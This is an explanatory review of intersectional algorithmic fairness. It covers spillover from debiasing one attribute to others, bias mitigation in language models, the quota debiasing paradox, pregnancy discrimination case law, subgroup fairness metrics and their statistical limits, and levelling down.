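If two protected attributes always went together, debiasing for one would also debias for the other. Chen and colleagues therefore expected less harm where the disadvantaged groups overlapped more. They measured the overlap with a correlation coefficient that runs from −1 to 1. They then compared it with the share of scenarios, across all 11 methods, in which the gap on the other attribute grew.

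| Dataset | Correlation between the two attributes | Gap on the other attribute grew (when targeting each in turn) |
|---|---|---|
| US census | 0.101 | 44.7% and 56.8% |
| COMPAS | 0.068 | 40.9% and 33.3% |
| Medical survey, first year | −0.015 | 74.2% and 64.4% |
| Medical survey, second year | −0.016 | 48.5% and 51.5% |
| Credit default | −0.069 | 84.1% and 76.5% |

The results fit the prediction, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two columns. But the evidence is weak, because the ten results come from only five datasets, whose correlations are all close to zero. The two years of the medical survey have almost the same correlation, yet spillover was much more common in the first year. Something other than overlap must have caused that difference.

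### Neural networks and health records

Chen and colleagues studied small networks. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, tested larger ones on chest X-rays and face photographs. They argue that spillover is more likely in these networks because they are flexible enough to meet a fairness target by changing their decisions about a whole cluster of similar images.

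For the X-rays, they added a penalty to training whenever the network's average error differed between men and women. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the gap between the sexes in diagnostic score fell from 0.088 to 0.016. This was mostly because the score for men fell from 0.896 to 0.835, while the score for women rose only from 0.808 to 0.819. The differences between age groups grew, but the test set contained only 234 X-rays, so chance could explain part of the change in each age group's results.

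Two other penalties, designed for equalized odds and for demographic parity, left a wider average gap between the sexes on the test images than ordinary training did. Cherepanova and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A large network can learn its training images so well that it makes few errors on either sex. There is then almost no gap to correct during training, even if the network performs unequally on new patients.

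One face recognition method trains the network to separate women's faces from one another more clearly. On new photographs of people in the training set, it cut the gap in recognition accuracy between men and women from 6.3 points to 1.4. But people with dark skin made up 6.3% of the images that the network began to get wrong and only 3.8% of those it began to get right. On a second set of photographs, labeled by race, accuracy fell for all four groups, by 4.6 points for Asian people, 4.5 for African people, 4.0 for white people and 2.6 for Indian people. For people who were not in the training set, the method widened the gender gap from 4.2 points to 8.1.

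Debiasing for one attribute can also help other groups. When researchers deliberately assigned wrong identities to some of the men's training photographs, the gender gap narrowed and accuracy for Asian people rose from 90.2% to 91.7%.

Only one of the experiments used an adversary, and it measured harm to the target groups themselves. A network learned to rewrite face representations so that the adversary would give the same answer, "male" or "female", for every face. Without this pressure, the adversary identified gender with 97.4% accuracy. The table shows how face recognition changed when the pressure was strongest.

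| Training | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Gap | Adversary's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure from the adversary | 94.1% | 89.5% | 4.6 points | 97.4% |
| Women's faces rewritten | 92.2% | 83.8% | 8.4 points | 44.0% |
| Men's faces rewritten | 87.7% | 85.9% | 1.8 points | 56.0% |

The adversary failed in both versions, but one almost doubled the gap between men and women. The other narrowed the gap by making recognition worse for everyone, most of all for men. This is an extreme form of levelling down, which means narrowing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other.

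Cherepanova and colleagues also explain why debiasing may harm a smaller group more. An adversary with no useful information does best by always guessing the larger group. If women are the majority, the network can lead the adversary to always guess "woman" by making its representations of men's faces more like those of women's faces, which damages recognition of men. This explanation depends on the network altering one group's representations and leaving the other's alone, but it could instead move both groups towards a common middle.

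Wang and Yang (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Attribute Fairness in Healthcare Predictive Modeling*, found similar spillover when predicting which patients would drop out of substance use treatment and which patients with sepsis would die. Debiasing for either sex or race could widen gaps on the other. Debiasing for the two in sequence tended to favor whichever came first, while debiasing for both together gave more balanced results.

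*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) cites two more studies. One compared methods for healthcare models and found that spillover depended on the method and, above all, on how the attributes were correlated. In the other, fairness improved by 21.05% for age and declined by only 1.85% for a second attribute. A developer might reasonably accept that trade-off, so the size of the spillover matters as well as how often it occurs.

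### The debiasing paradox

Even a simple quota can harm the people who were worst off to begin with. Smirnov, Lemmerich and Strohmaier (2021) call this the debiasing paradox in *Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of the most under-represented groups*. It can occur when a quota corrects for one attribute but the disadvantage actually comes from a second attribute that the quota ignores.

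Their model uses colored shapes, but we can restate it using one of their examples, women and people who care for children. Half of the applicants for a job are women. The ignored attribute is caring for children, which 80% of the women and 20% of the men do. True ability has the same distribution in every group, with a standard deviation of 1. Employers underrate carers by 1.5 and overrate women by 0.5.

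Women still receive lower ratings than men on average, because the penalty for caring lowers women's average rating by 1.5 × (80% − 20%) = 0.9 more than men's, which outweighs women's bonus of 0.5. An employer who looks only at sex will see a bias against women and may introduce a quota to hire the same share of women and men. The table shows our calculation of the result when the employer hires a fifth of all applicants.

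| Group | Share of applicants | Average error in rating | Hired without a quota | Hired with a quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women who are not carers | 10% | +0.5 | 49.6% | 59.1% |
| Men who are not carers | 40% | 0 | 30.5% | 24.6% |
| Women who are carers | 40% | −1.0 | 6.6% | 10.2% |
| Men who are carers | 10% | −1.5 | 2.2% | 1.4% |

Under the quota, the employer hires 20% of each sex, as intended. But the group that already had the best chances gains the most percentage points, and the group with the worst chances loses about a third of its few jobs. Smirnov and colleagues add that in some such cases the average true ability of the people selected also falls. This can happen when employers penalize behavior associated with women rather than penalizing women for being women.

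The quota lowers the cut-off for women and raises it for men, so every woman the employer would have hired without it still gets a job. Men who care for children lose because they face the higher cut-off as well as the penalty for caring. The paradox therefore doesn't show that a quota for women can harm a subgroup of women, but the example of the short-haired applicants showed that an adversary that forces a model to ignore sex can.

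Smirnov, Lemmerich and Strohmaier applied the idea to real data in a 2020 preprint, *Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of already underrepresented groups*. In pay records for 5,779 City of Chicago employees, a simulated quota for women in the best-paid positions would have further reduced the share of men who worked part-time, who were already underrepresented there. Among 80,210 scientists ranked by citations, a quota for women would have reduced the representation of men outside the United States, who were also underrepresented.

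The preprint also reports that a quota for students from smaller Russian towns would reduce the representation of poorer students from those towns. The rule as described can't have this effect, because giving a group more places doesn't take a place from anyone in it who already had one. Two of the subgroups may have been mixed up in the description.

These are simulations, but political scientists have seen a similar effect in elections. According to the University of Rochester's *Women quotas in politics lead to unintended consequences*, electoral quotas for women in India reduced the representation of lower-caste groups. This is the clearest case here of spillover affecting people, not only scores. But voters and parties can respond to a quota in ways that a model can't respond to an adversary, so we can't infer from this case how often adversarial debiasing would have the same result.

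### Four techniques on ten language models

The question takes a different form for language models, because most of them produce text rather than decisions about people. Researchers usually measure their bias with sets of test sentences or questions. Two recent studies used such tests to measure spillover, though neither used adversarial debiasing.

In November 2025, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*, tested four techniques on ten models with between one and seven billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models:

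- Logit steering finds a direction in the model's internal representation that corresponds to a bias, and removes it at one layer.
- Activation patching removes the same direction at the last five layers.
- BiasEdit changes a small part of the model's weights so that it finds stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences equally likely.
- Prompt debiasing tells the model to avoid the bias and gives examples of neutral statements.

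The researchers aimed each technique at gender, race, religion or profession in turn, for a total of 160 experiments. After each experiment, they measured all four kinds of bias with StereoSet, a benchmark that offers three ways to continue a sentence: one fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one makes no sense in context.

Their main score combines two measures. Coherence is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful continuation to the unrelated one. The stereotype score is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The combined score is

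coherence × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

The combined score improved significantly for the targeted bias in 20.6% of the experiments, but worsened significantly for untargeted biases in 31.5% of the 480 spillover measurements. When the target was race, for example, the score fell by an average of 1.70 points for race and 3.20 for profession. When the target was profession, the score for profession fell by 3.16.

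The combined score can fall without any increase in bias because it also depends on coherence. A model with a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 has a combined score of 72. If its coherence drops to 80 and its stereotype score stays at 60, the combined score falls to 64. Average coherence fell in seven of the ten models, and coherence fell by more than 20% in one experiment, so some of the reported spillover is general damage to the model.

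The techniques also often failed to reduce the bias they targeted. BiasEdit reduced the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of its experiments, but prompt debiasing did so in only 45.0%, activation patching in 42.5% and logit steering in 35.0%. Where the targeted bias did not fall, the side effects are not evidence that reducing one bias increases another. The results for religion are especially uncertain because they depend on only 78 test items. Chand and colleagues also acknowledge criticism of StereoSet, including doubts about whether some of its stereotypes reflect harmful bias.

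### Three models trained against gender bias

In February 2026, Paraschou and colleagues reported that direct preference optimization clearly reduced gender bias in three models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. This technique shows a model pairs of answers and makes it more likely to give the preferred one. The pairs came from 3,847 questions about gender in BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about social bias. The researchers then tested the models on other gender questions and on BBQ's eight other attributes.

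Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous. One question describes parents choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and a preschool with a female teacher, then asks who is a good preschool teacher. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The other half of the questions include enough information to identify the right person.

With both kinds of question combined, accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models, by an average of 14.5 percentage points for Mistral, 7.6 for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen. Results on the ambiguous questions alone were more mixed. The table shows how accuracy changed on the three attributes that caused most concern.

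| Ambiguous questions about | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | 88.8% → 77.8% (−11.0) | 57.6% → 43.3% (−14.3) | 88.1% → 85.7% (−2.4) |
| Sexual orientation | 92.4% → 92.3% (−0.2) | 73.4% → 67.8% (−5.6) | 96.3% → 94.2% (−2.1) |
| Disability | 76.9% → 79.1% (+2.2) | 50.8% → 46.8% (−4.0) | 91.1% → 95.4% (+4.2) |

Accuracy on ambiguous questions fell consistently only for physical appearance, and the drop was large in Mistral and Llama. The smaller changes in Qwen are harder to interpret because the published significance tests for that model contain errors, including a probability greater than 1. Accuracy rose on most other attributes, including race, where it improved by 6.6 points in Mistral, 11.6 in Llama and 1.5 in Qwen.

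The decline for physical appearance may have occurred partly because the models named a person more often. On appearance questions that did contain enough information, accuracy rose by 25.1 points in Mistral, 20.3 in Llama and 8.8 in Qwen. A model that names a person more often will do better on those questions and worse on the ambiguous ones. On ambiguous questions, accuracy also counts a guess as wrong whether it follows a stereotype or contradicts it. The results therefore show that the models guessed more often on the appearance questions, but not that their guesses were more prejudiced.

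One part of this study comes close to testing a subgroup within the targeted attribute. Paraschou and colleagues kept BBQ's 864 questions about transgender people out of the gender training and tested the models on them separately. The table compares the results with those for the other gender questions that the models had not seen.

| Model | Other gender questions | Questions about transgender people | Gap before | Gap after |
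|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.7% → 94.3% | 72.8% → 86.5% | 0.9 points | 7.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5% → 93.7% | 72.2% → 83.7% | 6.2 points | 10.0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.1% → 98.4% | 83.3% → 85.3% | 10.7 points | 13.1 points |

Accuracy improved on the questions about transgender people, so training against gender bias did not harm this subgroup overall. But accuracy improved more on the other gender questions, which widened the gap between the two sets in all three models. This is unsurprising because the training contained no examples about transgender people. It suggests that a subgroup missing from the training data can fall behind even when no adversary is used to remove information about it. However, the two sets of questions differ in content, so the gap is only a rough measure of how the models treat the two groups.

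### Is a second attribute like a hidden subgroup?

These studies support the general warning that fairness on one attribute doesn't guarantee fairness on others. They are weaker evidence about pregnant women, because a second attribute such as race varies among both men and women, while pregnancy occurs almost entirely in one sex.

Debiasing can widen the gap on another attribute without harming a hidden subgroup, or the reverse. In the lending example at the start, debiasing for gender doubled the racial gap, but no subgroup of women lost approvals. If a hiring model instead rejects pregnant women and accepts other women of the same races in their place, pregnant women are harmed but the racial gap stays the same, and none of the spillover tests would detect the change.

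Chen and colleagues' measure of intersectional fairness comes closer to measuring harm to subgroups, because non-white women are a subgroup of women. But it gives only the largest gap among the four subgroups, not which one fell behind. Those subgroups are also large and labeled, unlike a hidden subgroup. Later experiments on text classifiers debiased for combinations of attributes, and Grari and colleagues' ROAD experiments on gaps within parts of the data, address these two problems more directly.

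None of these studies tests adversarial debiasing on pregnant women, or on another unlabeled subgroup that lies wholly within one protected group. A simple test would be to train the same model with and without a gender adversary on medical records that list pregnancy, hiding the pregnancy column from both versions. Researchers could then compare the two versions' errors among pregnant women, other women and men, and repeat the training several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

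The main obstacle to measuring how often this happens is the small number of patients in each subgroup. In a hospital with 25 pregnant patients, one changed prediction moves that subgroup's accuracy by four percentage points. Antonio Ferrara warns in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) that standard audits often report unfairness in small intersectional groups when the difference is only noise. Researchers comparing two separate samples would need about 290 pregnant patients in each, by the usual formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%. If 2.5% of patients are pregnant, each sample would need about 11,600 patients, although testing the original and debiased models on the same patients would usually reduce the number.

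## Which subgroups should count, and how is unfairness between them measured?

Before researchers compare a model's results for pregnant women and others, they have to decide that pregnant women are a group worth comparing. Courts have disagreed for fifty years about whether treating pregnant women worse is a form of sex discrimination. If it is, equal results for men and women don't show that a model is fair to women; otherwise, a developer who has equalized those results has no gender gap left to fix.

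### Is a pregnancy gap a gender gap?

In *Geduldig v. Aiello* (1974), the US Supreme Court considered a California insurance program that paid people who were temporarily unable to work, but not if the cause was a normal pregnancy. The justices ruled six to three that this was not sex discrimination under the Constitution. They reasoned that the program divided workers into pregnant women and nonpregnant persons, a group that included both sexes. The dissenters replied that the program covered conditions that affect only or mainly men, such as those requiring prostate surgery, while excluding one that affects only women.

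In *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976), the Court extended this reasoning to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans sex discrimination in employment. Congress reversed that result with the Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978, which defines sex discrimination to include discrimination because of pregnancy, childbirth or related medical conditions. But Congress could change only the statute, so *Geduldig* still governs constitutional claims.

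The European Court of Justice took the opposite view in *Dekker* (1990). A Dutch youth center had turned down Elisabeth Dekker, its selection committee's preferred candidate, because she was pregnant and its insurer would not reimburse the cost of her leave. The court reasoned that only women can be refused a job because of pregnancy, so the refusal was direct sex discrimination even though no men had applied.

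The US Supreme Court relied on *Geduldig* again in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), when it upheld a Tennessee law that bars doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria. Only transgender minors seek the drugs for that purpose, but both transgender and other minors might seek them for other purposes. The majority therefore concluded that the law does not classify people by transgender status.

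The American and European courts agreed on who belongs to each group. In the hospital with 500 men and 500 women, all 25 pregnant patients are women, and so are 475 of the 975 others. The European court gave weight to the first fact in *Dekker*, and the American court gave weight to the second in *Geduldig*.

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), five Black women sued over layoffs based on seniority. Kimberlé Crenshaw, a legal scholar, recounts the case in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), which introduced the term "intersectionality". General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a later recession. The trial court rejected the sex discrimination claim because the company had hired white women before 1964. It suggested that the plaintiffs pursue race discrimination through another lawsuit, and it refused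 to consider race and sex together because it feared creating new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". An appeals court later declined to fully endorse this reasoning.

Crenshaw argued that a court that examines race and sex separately will tend to judge sex discrimination by what happens to white women and race discrimination by what happens to Black men, and so overlook Black women. An audit that checks only marginal fairness, meaning fairness for each attribute separately, can overlook such subgroups in the same way.

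### Three measures on one table

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, including 25 pregnant women, and two hiring models each select 500 applicants to interview. Model A invites half of each sex but almost no pregnant women. Model B invites somewhat more men than women, but invites pregnant women at about the same rate as other women.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Men invited | 250 of 500 (50.0%) | 265 of 500 (53.0%) |
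| Women who are not pregnant invited | 248 of 475 (52.2%) | 223 of 475 (46.9%) |
| Pregnant women invited | 2 of 25 (8.0%) | 12 of 25 (48.0%) |
| Subgroup unfairness (0 is ideal) | 0.0105 | 0.0150 |
| Differential fairness, ε (0 is ideal) | 1.88 | 0.12 |
| Lowest rate divided by highest (1 is ideal) | 0.15 | 0.89 |

The first measure comes from Kearns and colleagues, whose classifier that accepts only Black men and white women showed how subgroups can cancel out. They calculate, for every group and subgroup,

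share of the population × |overall acceptance rate − subgroup's acceptance rate|

and judge the model by the highest result. For pregnant women under Model A, this is 0.025 × |0.50 − 0.08| = 0.0105. In other words, they received 10.5 fewer invitations than they would have at the average rate, out of 1,000 applicants. Kearns and colleagues also define a version for false positive rates, which uses only people whose true outcome is negative.

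Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, proposed differential fairness, which compares subgroups by ratio and ignores their size. It takes the largest ratio between any two subgroups' rates, for either outcome, and reports its natural logarithm:

ε = max ln(rate in one subgroup / rate in another)

Under Model A, women who are not pregnant are 6.5 times as likely as pregnant women to get an invitation, and ln 6.5 is about 1.88. The measure extends the 80% rule, a US guideline for employers that treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as evidence of adverse impact. That threshold corresponds to an ε of 0.22.

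Other measures focus on the worst-off group. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) describes max-min fairness as the ratio between the highest and lowest subgroup values, as in the table's last row. A simpler version uses only the lowest rate, which is 8.0% for Model A and 46.9% for Model B.

Which model is fairer depends on the measure. Model A scores better on the size-weighted measure, and Model B scores much better on the other two. Even if Model A's last two invitations for pregnant women went to other women, its size-weighted score would rise only to 0.0125, which is still better than Model B's.

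### Why weight a gap by the size of the group?

Kearns and colleagues weight by size because estimates for small groups are unreliable. With only 25 pregnant applicants, chance can move their invitation rate by up to about 20 percentage points in either direction. Multiplying by their share of all applicants, 0.025, shrinks that uncertainty to half a point. Weighting lets Kearns and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the weighted gaps in a sample will be close to the true ones for every subgroup at once, provided the rules that define the subgroups aren't too complex.

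They also point out that some limit on which subgroups count is unavoidable. Otherwise, anyone could define a subgroup as the people a model misclassified and claim that the model is unfair to them.

The objection to weighting by group size is that it lowers the standard for the people who may need protection most. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that if the largest permitted score is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection. The model could be wrong about everyone in the group and right about everyone else, and still pass. They say this violates a principle they call "minimal justice", which requires only that the standard be no lower for disadvantaged groups than for others.

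They add that the weighting can reward a developer for having little data about a group. Suppose a model is correct for 15% of a group's members and 85% of people overall. The weighted gap is 0.007 if the group makes up 1% of the data. If the developer collects more records and the group's share rises to 20%, the gap becomes 0.14, although the model is no worse.

Foulds and colleagues make a similar objection but accept that someone could defend the weighting on utilitarian grounds, since it prioritizes harms that affect many people. Dropping the weight would also lose Kearns and colleagues' statistical guarantee. The weighted score is therefore a legitimate measure of how many decisions a disparity affects in total, but a poor measure of how badly a model treats any one group.

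### What differential fairness adds

Foulds and colleagues prove that a model's ε for any one attribute, or any smaller set of attributes, is no higher than its ε for all the attributes combined. This is because the rate for women, for example, is an average of the rates for different subgroups of women, so it can't lie outside their range. An auditor using their measure therefore needs to check only the subgroups defined by all the attributes together. With four yes-or-no attributes there are 16 of these, while an auditor using the size-weighted measure would have to check 80 groups and subgroups to cover every level.

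One example is a table of university admissions by gender and race. The value of ε is 0.23 for gender, 0.87 for race and 1.51 for the two together. The 1.51 comes from the rejection rates, which are 7% for the most successful subgroup and 31% for the least successful, a ratio of 4.5. Their admission rates are 93% and 69%, a ratio of only 1.35. Because ε takes both outcomes into account, a rare outcome can determine its value.

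The ratio can also become infinite when a group is very small, as it would if a model invited none of the 25 pregnant women. Foulds and colleagues avoid this by adding a small number to every count, but the result then depends on which number they add. If the model invited 250 of the 475 other women, their estimated invitation rate would be about 14 times that of pregnant women after adding 1, and about 130 times after adding 0.1. Němeček and colleagues warn that when many attributes create many nearly empty subgroups, the choice of number determines the score and the measure becomes uninformative.

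Measured unfairness also depends on whether an auditor uses a model's probabilities or its final decisions. Foulds and colleagues trained a classifier on census records with a penalty on ε. Compared with an ordinary classifier, the largest ratio between subgroups fell from 5.2 to 1.5 when measured from probabilities, but only from 8.3 to 5.0 when measured from yes-or-no decisions. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) explains how the two measurements can differ. If a model gives everyone in one group a probability of 49% and everyone in another 51%, a cut-off of 50% rejects the whole first group and accepts the whole second group.

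### How small can a subgroup be?

Every additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of smallest subgroups. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 for a plausible European audit with three yes-or-no attributes, three categories of gender, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, not including age. A dataset of 10,000 people would average fewer than four people per subgroup.

They use a standard formula for the uncertainty in a group's accuracy. If the true accuracy is *m* and the group has *n* people, the 90% confidence interval is approximately

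*m* ± 1.64 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*)

with the observed accuracy standing in for the true one. Suppose the hospital's model is right about 18 of the 25 pregnant patients, or 72%. The interval runs from 57% to 87%. If it is right about 400 of the 500 men, or 80%, the interval runs only from 77% to 83%. The model may be far worse for pregnant patients than for men, or it may be slightly better.

Himmelreich and colleagues propose two ways to report this. An optimist assumes the model is good enough until the data show otherwise, and uses the upper end of each group's interval. A pessimist requires proof that the model is good enough, and uses the lower end. Each then reports the lowest of these figures. In the hospital, the optimist would report 83%, the upper end for men, because the upper end for pregnant patients is higher. The pessimist would report 57%, the lower end for pregnant patients.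 The optimist's figure therefore doesn't reflect the small group's results, even though the model's observed accuracy for that group is eight points lower.

The optimist's measure could also discourage developers from collecting data, since more data might reveal a problem. This disincentive did not appear when Himmelreich and colleagues simulated data collection on standard fairness datasets, because both measures tended to improve as the data grew. But the models also became more accurate with more data, and a developer whose model did not improve would still have a reason not to collect more.

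Small samples can still reveal severe harm. For Model A's two invitations among 25 pregnant women, the formula gives an impossible interval of −1% to 17%, because it works badly for small groups with rates near zero. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), which forms part of Ferrara's thesis, therefore uses the usual formula for large groups and a Bayesian estimate for small ones. A simple Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every rate as equally likely gives Model A an interval of 3% to 22%, far below the 50% for men. Ferrara calls the smallest gap that an audit can detect in a group of a given size the "resolution limit".

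*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* turns this idea into a score called the significant excess. It compares each subgroup with everyone else, calculates a confidence interval for the gap, and takes the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. Under Model A, the gap between pregnant women and everyone else is 43 points. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of 32 to 54 points, so the score is 32. Under Model B, the gap is 2 points and the interval includes zero, so the score is 0.

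A score of zero means only that there isn't enough evidence of a gap. With 25 people and rates near 50%, a real gap of 15 points would usually score zero. The paper also averages the score over all subgroups, which can hide a single bad result. If pregnant women scored 32 points and 79 other subgroups scored zero, the average would be 0.4 points.

### Why is it hard to find the worst-treated subgroup?

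An auditor can easily compare rates across a few named subgroups, but it is difficult to search a vast number of possible subgroups for the one that a model treats worst.

Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to a well-known machine learning problem, in which the auditor has to predict a model's decisions from people's protected attributes alone. A rule that predicts rejection better than chance describes a subgroup that the model treats worse. The adversary in debiasing does the reverse and predicts a protected attribute from the model's decisions. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always solve the auditor's problem, even when the subgroups have simple definitions, such as a list of required characteristics.

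*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) shows that the search remains hard even in a very simple setting. Each attribute is a number that follows a bell curve. To define a subgroup, the auditor gives each attribute a weight, adds up each person's weighted values, and includes everyone whose total is above zero. Every such subgroup contains half the population, so the difficulty doesn't come from small groups.

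They prove that no algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of attributes can reliably find a subgroup close to the worst one, or even one with a small fraction of the worst subgroup's unfairness, where the fraction may shrink polynomially as attributes are added. An earlier result covered only the broader class of subgroups whose cut-off need not be zero. Both results assume that learning with errors is hard. The problem is to tell whether a set of noisy equations has a hidden solution or is random, and several modern encryption systems rely on its difficulty.

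These theorems concern the worst case as the number of attributes grows. A hospital can still compare pregnant women with other patients. Kearns and colleagues searched for unfairness across 18 protected attributes in a crime dataset, using ordinary regression as a shortcut, and found that this worked well in practice. But the shortcut can miss a subgroup, so finding no unfairness doesn't prove that none exists.

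Němeček and colleagues instead use mixed-integer optimization, which can find the exact worst subgroup by ruling out many candidates at once. Its running time can grow exponentially, though the best software for such problems has become about 22% faster each year, not counting hardware improvements. The researchers also prove that the worst subgroup by Kearns and colleagues' measure is the one whose share of accepted people differs most from its share of rejected people. Under Model A, for example, pregnant women are 0.4% of those invited and 4.6% of those rejected, and no group has a larger difference than these 4.2 percentage points.

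### Levelling down

A smaller gap can result from levelling down, as in the experiment that made face recognition worse for both men and women. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term for cases where the better-off group's loss is not needed to help anyone else. They argue that it is especially hard to defend in medicine, where accuracy is valuable in itself. Missing more cancers in men does not help a model find more in women. When the number of interviews is fixed, though, a place that one applicant loses can go to another.

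They also object that levelling down shows a lack of equal concern for the people it harms, and that it does not serve the purposes of equality law or many theories of justice. They propose minimum rate constraints, which require a model to reach an acceptable level for every group instead of the same level for all. For example, a hospital might require a screening model to find at least 90% of cancers in each group. Someone must still choose the minimum, and a model may be unable to reach it for a group with little data.

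*Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) shows that differential fairness can reward levelling down. If one model has true positive rates of 50% for the worst-off group and 60% for the best-off, and another has rates of 65% and 95%, the second is better for both groups. But its ε is higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18, because its groups are further apart.

They also warn that levelling down is easy to overlook when there are many subgroups. Most people belong to neither the best-off nor the worst-off subgroup, so a model's overall accuracy may hardly change.

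To expose levelling down, they propose a score that combines the worst-off group's error rate with a comparison of the two groups:

α × worst group's error rate + (1 − α) × relative term

Lower scores are meant to indicate greater fairness, and α sets how much the worst-off group's own results count. But the paper is inconsistent about the relative term. The published formula divides the best group's error rate by the worst group's. This ratio is highest, at 1, when the groups are equal, so the formula penalizes equality. The paper's worked example makes sense only if the term is one minus that ratio, but its experimental scores match the published formula.

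Even the corrected version often fails to expose levelling down. In the example of the two models, the one that is worse for both groups scores better unless α is above 0.81. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend an α of 0.5 by default and 0.75 when the worst-off group matters most, so the worse model scores better at both settings. They also suggest plotting the score for every value of α, which would show the conflict, but reporting the best and worst groups' rates directly is simpler.

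In their experiments, they trained models to detect smiles in celebrity photographs and anxiety in written answers, using four attributes to define the subgroups for each task. The table gives false positive rates for the best-off and worst-off subgroups, with differential fairness in brackets.

| Method | Smiles: best / worst group | Anxiety: best / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 8% / 36% (0.36) | 27% / 50% (0.38) |
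| Adversarial debiasing | 7% / 32% (0.31) | 28% / 53% (0.43) |
| FairGrad (changes each group's weight in training) | 14% / 39% (0.34) | 33% / 59% (0.49) |
| INLP (removes attributes by projection) | 9% / 34% (0.32) | 27% / 49% (0.36) |

On the photographs, FairGrad made both groups worse off, yet its differential fairness score improved slightly. Adversarial debiasing reduced errors for both groups there, so it did not level down. On the written answers, its error rates were slightly higher than the ordinary model's, but the differences were well within the variation between runs. Maheshwari and colleagues count any method that makes either group worse off as levelling down, which is a broader definition than Mittelstadt and colleagues use. By that definition, INLP levelled down on the photographs because it made the best-off group one point worse off, although it also helped the worst-off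 group by two points, a trade many people would accept.

### Do combinations of attributes capture intersectionality?

The measures so far treat intersectional fairness as equality between combinations of attributes. In *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, the philosopher Youjin Kong (2022) argues that this leaves out what intersectionality is about, which is how systems of oppression such as racism and sexism work together. One example is commercial face recognition, which had error rates of 21% to 35% for Black women and at most 0.3% for white men. The immediate cause may be that the training data contained few Black women. Kong asks why, and points to the assumptions of the people who collect images and the lack of Black women among developers, causes that equalizing the error rates would leave in place.

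One reply is that researchers can measure a disparity without ignoring its causes. Kong accepts that they can keep the language of attributes, as long as they examine identity in relation to power. Foulds and colleagues discuss structural oppression and base their measure on it. They argue that differences between groups in merit or risk often result from unfair treatment, so a fair system should usually correct them.

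That assumption is too strong for some uses. A model that warned every pregnant patient about a dangerous drug, and nobody else, would have an infinite ε even though it was working correctly. Foulds and colleagues offer a variant that compares people only within the same category of some legitimate factor, such as the university department to which they applied. But the formula doesn't specify which factors are legitimate, so someone has to decide. The measures from Himmelreich and colleagues require the model to perform well enough for everyone, but not equally well. A hospital could apply them to the accuracy of its warnings without requiring equal numbers of warnings.

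Kanubala and Valera, in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, raise a narrower objection. They distinguish separate disadvantages that add up from a disadvantage that arises only from a combination. For two attributes, they measure the second kind by the interaction, which for race and sex can be written as

non-white women − non-white men − white women + white men

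where each term is that subgroup's approval rate. Consider two lenders, each with equal numbers of applicants from the four subgroups.

| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 60% | 60% |
| White women | 45% | 30% |
| Non-white men | 45% | 30% |
| Non-white women | 30% | 60% |
| Interaction | 0 points | 60 points |

The first lender penalizes applicants separately for being women and for being non-white. The second treats men and women equally overall, and white and non-white applicants equally overall, so its unfairness appears only when gender and race are considered together. Yet both lenders have a size-weighted measure of 0.0375, an ε of 0.69, and a lowest rate that is half the highest.

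In experiments on artificial loan data, Kanubala and Valera found that the existing measures responded more strongly to separate disadvantages than to interactions. The experimental design may partly explain this, since two separate penalties will usually leave a group further behind than a single joint penalty of similar size. Crenshaw's account is also broader than Kanubala and Valera's definition. She wrote that Black women sometimes experience the combined effects of race and sex discrimination, and sometimes discrimination specifically as Black women. An auditor looking for harm to Black women therefore needs to detect both, and can report the interaction separately to help explain the cause.

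Kong's other main objection is that equality between combinations gives no way to decide which subgroups count. If every combination matters, an auditor must keep dividing people, for instance into Black women who are working-class, queer and disabled, until each group is a single person. If only some combinations matter, the auditor can choose them arbitrarily, and the model can be unfair to those left out. The judge in *DeGraffenreid* had a similar worry about endless combinations, and so refused to recognize any.

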